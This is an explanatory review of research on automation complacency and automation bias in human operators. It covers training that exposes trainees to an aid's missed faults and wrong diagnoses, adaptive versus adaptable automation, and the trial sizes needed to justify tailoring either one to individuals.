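Training can raise everyone's performance without making people more alike. Suppose one operator checks 40% of the readings needed to verify an aid's advice and another checks 90%. A course that adds five points to both leaves them 50 points apart. A course that halves what each person leaves unchecked brings them to 70% and 95%, which are 25 points apart. To find out whether training reduces individual differences, researchers therefore have to compare how much people vary with and without training, as well as their average performance.

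### Practice and priorities

More practice alone seems to do little to reduce complacency. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues published in 2001, up to 60 minutes of practice did not reduce it. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people without pilot training ten minutes of manual practice, then either 30 or 60 minutes with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. Their main finding was that automation with constant high reliability made people more complacent. These people also felt that the work had become easier by the end.

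This is not very surprising, because practising with automation that nearly always works also gives people more evidence that checking is unnecessary.

Variable-priority training is more promising because it teaches people how to divide their attention. Trainees do all the tasks together, but the instructor changes which one they should prioritize. For example, they might concentrate on the gauges for one block and on steering for the next, and so learn how much their performance on each task drops when they neglect it. In research by Parasuraman's group, this training improved multitasking. There was also a trend towards less complacency, but that is weak evidence of an effect.

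A later experiment on process control, the supervision of industrial plants, used a similar method called emphasis shift training. It helped people diagnose new kinds of faults when combined with training in situation awareness. However, emphasis shift training did less to improve people's control of the system than the researchers had expected. These findings are all averages, so the training may have helped careful and careless monitors equally.

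### Letting operators see the aid fail

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 experiment, which measured complacency by how many of the necessary readings people checked, also tested training. The researchers warned both groups that the simulated life-support system's diagnostic aid could fail. One group also received some wrong diagnoses from the aid during training.

People who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked more readings, though still not all the necessary ones. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. These five had generally checked less than the others. Five errors are too few to show whether the training prevented any. If each group had 12 people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the group that received just the warning.

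Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same simulation to study what happens when an aid fails to report a fault at all. They analysed data from 23 engineering students, who had all heard the warning. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and none for the rest. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

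| | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Share of necessary readings checked after a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |

The training made a large difference at the first missed fault but almost none at the second, presumably because the students who had only been warned had by then experienced a failure. This suggests that the training lets operators experience their first failure when it does no harm. That could be very valuable if a single missed fault can destroy a spacecraft, but there is little reason to expect the same improvement at every later failure.

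In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that seeing an aid fail affected people more than seeing it work reliably, so one failure can apparently outweigh a lot of good experience. The effect may still fade over months without failures, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts. Operators might therefore need refresher training, though a 100-minute test cannot show how often.

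The effect was also specific to the kind of failure the students had seen. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. This makes sense, because even the students who had seen the aid miss two faults in training had seen it diagnose the other eight correctly. They had learned to watch for faults while the aid was silent, but had no new reason to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues note the reverse in earlier work, where seeing wrong diagnoses did not make people check more while the aid was silent.

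Jürgen Sauer and colleagues (2016) found a similar problem after a longer delay. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with an aid that was always right, one that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses, or one that sometimes missed faults. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Trainees who see only one kind of failure may therefore be unprepared for the other.

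The three groups differed in trust after training, but the differences disappeared during the test. This should reassure employers who worry that showing failures will put people off a useful aid. It also suggests that people's trust soon depends more on the system they are using than on their training.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The review's definition of automation bias includes overlooking a fault because the aid gave no alert. Showing students faults that the aid had missed cut this error from 80% to 18% at the first failure, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that training makes no difference.

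The claim is more reasonable if "prevented" means "eliminated", because some students still overlooked faults after the training, and most followed the wrong diagnosis. The review also seems right about instructions, since 80% of the time students overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, even though they had been told that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

About a fifth of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. They may not have taken in what they saw, or may have trusted the aid more than their own interpretation. Training in how to check might help them more than another reminder to check.

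### Do people become more alike?

The students still varied a lot after training. Based on the published test of the difference between the groups, the estimated standard deviation within each group was about 5.3 readings requested per minute before a fault, more than the 4.6 difference between the groups' averages. If the numbers follow a bell curve, there is about a 27% chance that a randomly chosen student who had only heard the warning would check more than one who had also seen missed faults.

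The test assumes that both groups varied equally, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the variation among students. The share of students who overlooked a fault doesn't help much either, because each student encountered only two faults that the automation missed, and a student who caught one could have been vigilant or lucky.

But the experiment found a way to identify people who might need more training. During the first nine faults, when the aid was right, the students who later rejected its wrong diagnosis checked 89% of the necessary readings, while those who followed it checked only 49%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65 between earlier checking and catching the error. With 23 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, but even 0.3 would be a respectable correlation for a questionnaire on complacency.

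However, how carefully students had checked diagnoses earlier did not indicate how vigilant they were in general. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had watched the system about as closely as the others while the aid was silent, and had overlooked about as many of the faults it missed. This is some evidence that compliance and reliance can vary separately between people, as well as between alarms. An employer would therefore have to record both how operators check diagnoses and how they monitor the system when the aid is silent, then show each operator the kind of failure they are least prepared for. Training length could also vary if some people learn to supervise automation faster, as the COMT study suggested.

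### Automation that responds to the operator

Designers can also change what the automation does for each person. Adaptive automation adjusts itself, while adaptable automation lets the operator set the level. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe a trade-off between the two in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. Adaptive automation may change when the operator does not expect it, but adaptable automation gives the operator one more task.

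Adaptive automation needs a trigger, and some triggers ignore individual differences. The simplest trigger is an event, such as an increase in traffic. In a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, military air traffic controllers used an aid that gave advice on aircraft descents. Their pupils and heart rates indicated less workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. But every controller got the aid at the same level of traffic, whether or not they were struggling. A trigger based on a model of the typical operator has the same limitation.

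Automation triggered by a person's performance responds to the individual. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this with people who supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In the adaptive condition, a program took over identifying targets for the aircraft only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. In another condition, everyone got this help from a fixed point in the mission, and in a third, nobody got it at all.

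After that point, people noticed more changes with either kind of help than with none, and noticed the most in the adaptive condition. They also reported less workload with either kind of help. The advantage over fixed help is odd, because fixed help reached everyone, including those who were struggling. Let *p* be the share of people below the threshold, *g* their average gain from the help, and *h* the average gain of everyone else. Fixed help should then raise the average by

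*p*·*g* + (1 − *p*)·*h*

while adaptive help should raise it by only *p*·*g*. Adaptive help can do better only if *h* is negative, meaning that the help harms people who were already doing well. This is possible, since they might lose track of the targets or spend time checking the program. It would be an important individual difference, but chance could also explain the result, and one would have to compare the two kinds of people directly to find out.

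A performance trigger also has to work quickly, often from little evidence. Suppose a system turns on help when someone notices fewer than half of the last ten changes. A person who notices 60% of changes in the long run would get unnecessary help about 17% of the time, and one who notices only 40% would go without help about 37% of the time. If the system used the last 40 changes, these errors would fall to about 7% and 13%, but the person might struggle for a long time before getting help. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which may be too slow for real missions.

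Physiological signals are faster, but as of 2007 nobody had shown that they worked dependably in rough field conditions. Workload is also a problematic trigger, however it is measured, because, as *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out, skill and training increase a person's capacity, while fatigue and extreme working conditions reduce it. Asking operators how tired or busy they are would avoid some of this difficulty, but in the air traffic experiments the ratings that predicted recovery changed from one study to the next.

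Even when automation switches on at the right time, it has to help with the right task. Taylor and colleagues had 60 students steer a robot vehicle, watch its video for threats and watch a map for changes. Most of the difficulty was visual. One group had a sound that announced each change on the map, and the other had automatic steering. Compared with help that stayed on throughout, help that came on only in demanding periods lowered workload for the sound group but raised it for the steering group. Steering had been fairly easy, so perhaps the students gained little from handing it over and still had to adjust each time it switched.

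Sauer's group compared adaptive and adaptable automation in an earlier experiment with 36 people using a life-support simulation. The level of automation changed in response to events for some participants and in response to their own performance for others, while the rest chose the level themselves. None of the three methods clearly led to better performance. People who chose the level themselves managed the system more actively and were more confident, while those whose performance changed the level reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. People may find it unpleasant when a machine steps in whenever they do badly. If so, the operators who most need the help might also find it the most stressful.

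### Do people choose the right level?

Adaptable automation doesn't require a psychological test or a trigger, but operators have to know what suits them. Jennifer Thropp and colleagues examined this in *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018). They gave 303 students a questionnaire on attention control and selected participants from the top and bottom quarters of the scores. The students rated their own ability to focus and shift attention, so their scores may not match those from the performance tests that Engle and colleagues use.

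The task was to tell briefly flashed lines from slightly longer ones, and short tones from longer ones. An aid was right 90% of the time. In the first experiment, 36 students could switch between four levels whenever they liked:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The student decides without the aid |
| 2 | The student answers, sees the aid's answer and can change their own |
| 3 | Level 2 applies to one side of the screen and one ear, level 4 to the other |
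| 4 | The aid answers, and the student has three seconds to veto it |

Students with low attention control spent 44% of their time at level 4 and 14% working without the aid, compared with 29% and 30% for those with high attention control. Thropp and colleagues conclude that people with lower attention control prefer more automation, but the overall test for a difference between the two groups' choices was not significant. In the original survey of 303 students, those with low attention control said they would want only slightly more help in a similar task (68% against 62% on a scale from no help to full automation).

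In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the level at either 2 or 4 for 32 other students. Those at level 4 were better at telling the short signals from the long ones (*d′* = 2.27, against 1.77 at level 2). Neither attention control nor its interaction with level had a significant effect, so the experiment gave no sign that designers should set the level according to attention control.

However, the experiment could have missed even a large difference of this kind, because it had only eight students for each combination of attention control and level. Calculated from the published statistics, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' gains was nearly 1.0 in *d′*, about twice the average gain.

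Thropp and colleagues also conclude that students performed better with a fixed level than with a choice. However, they drew this comparison across two experiments, without randomly assigning students to have a choice or not. In the first experiment, where students could choose, they used level 4 only a little over a third of the time, while half of the students in the second were at level 4 throughout. The students with a choice may have chosen too little help, though deciding when to switch could also have distracted them.

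Even the students at level 4 seem to have wanted too much control. An aid that correctly identifies about 90% of both short and long signals has a *d′* of about 2.56, so a student who never vetoed the aid would have scored higher than the average of 2.27. Their vetoes apparently lowered their scores overall, as overrides do when busy operators are less accurate than their aid.

One result does favour choice. Students with low attention control were about equally cautious in reporting short lines and short tones when they could choose the level, but more cautious about the lines when it was fixed. Choice may have helped them treat the two tasks more evenly, but it didn't clearly make them more accurate.

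People might choose better if the system showed them how they had performed at each level. Someone who learned that most of their vetoes had been wrong could switch to level 4 and stop vetoing. Sauer's group also tried prompting people to choose a level and forcing them to choose one. In an experiment with 60 people, free, prompted and forced choice all reduced the harm from loud noise, partly because people chose high levels of automation.

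### How much evidence does each approach need?

Training everyone requires the least evidence. An employer needs to know only that trained operators do better on average than untrained ones, not why operators differ. If training raises performance by half a standard deviation, a randomised trial with about 125 people has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

To justify tailored training, researchers have to show that a course helps some people more than others. Suppose they split people into two equal groups by test score, and the course helps one group by half a standard deviation more than the other. A trial would need about 500 people to have a good chance of detecting this difference, because it has to compare two effects, each estimated from half of the sample. It would need about 2,000 to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiments that showed people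 an aid's failures had between 23 and 45 participants.

Tailoring automation to a trait requires just as large a trial. The trial must also show that each group does best with a different level of automation, unless the higher level is too scarce to give to everyone. An employer would have to repeat the trial after major updates.

Automation that responds to a person's performance doesn't require anyone to predict from a trait who will struggle, but it does require evidence that stepping in helps. Improvement after the system steps in does not prove this, because of regression to the mean: unusually poor performance tends to recover even without help. Researchers could test the effect by having the system step in at random on half of the occasions when a person's performance falls below the threshold. They could also randomize help on some occasions when the person is doing well, to find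 out whether unnecessary help does harm. Each person would provide many comparisons, so researchers could learn more from the same number of people.

An employer could test tailored training in a similar way, using records of how much operators check the aid when it is right. The employer would randomly choose half of those who check least to practise with the kinds of failure they are likely to miss. Several months later, the employer could plant failures in a simulator and compare how well both halves and the more careful operators detect them.
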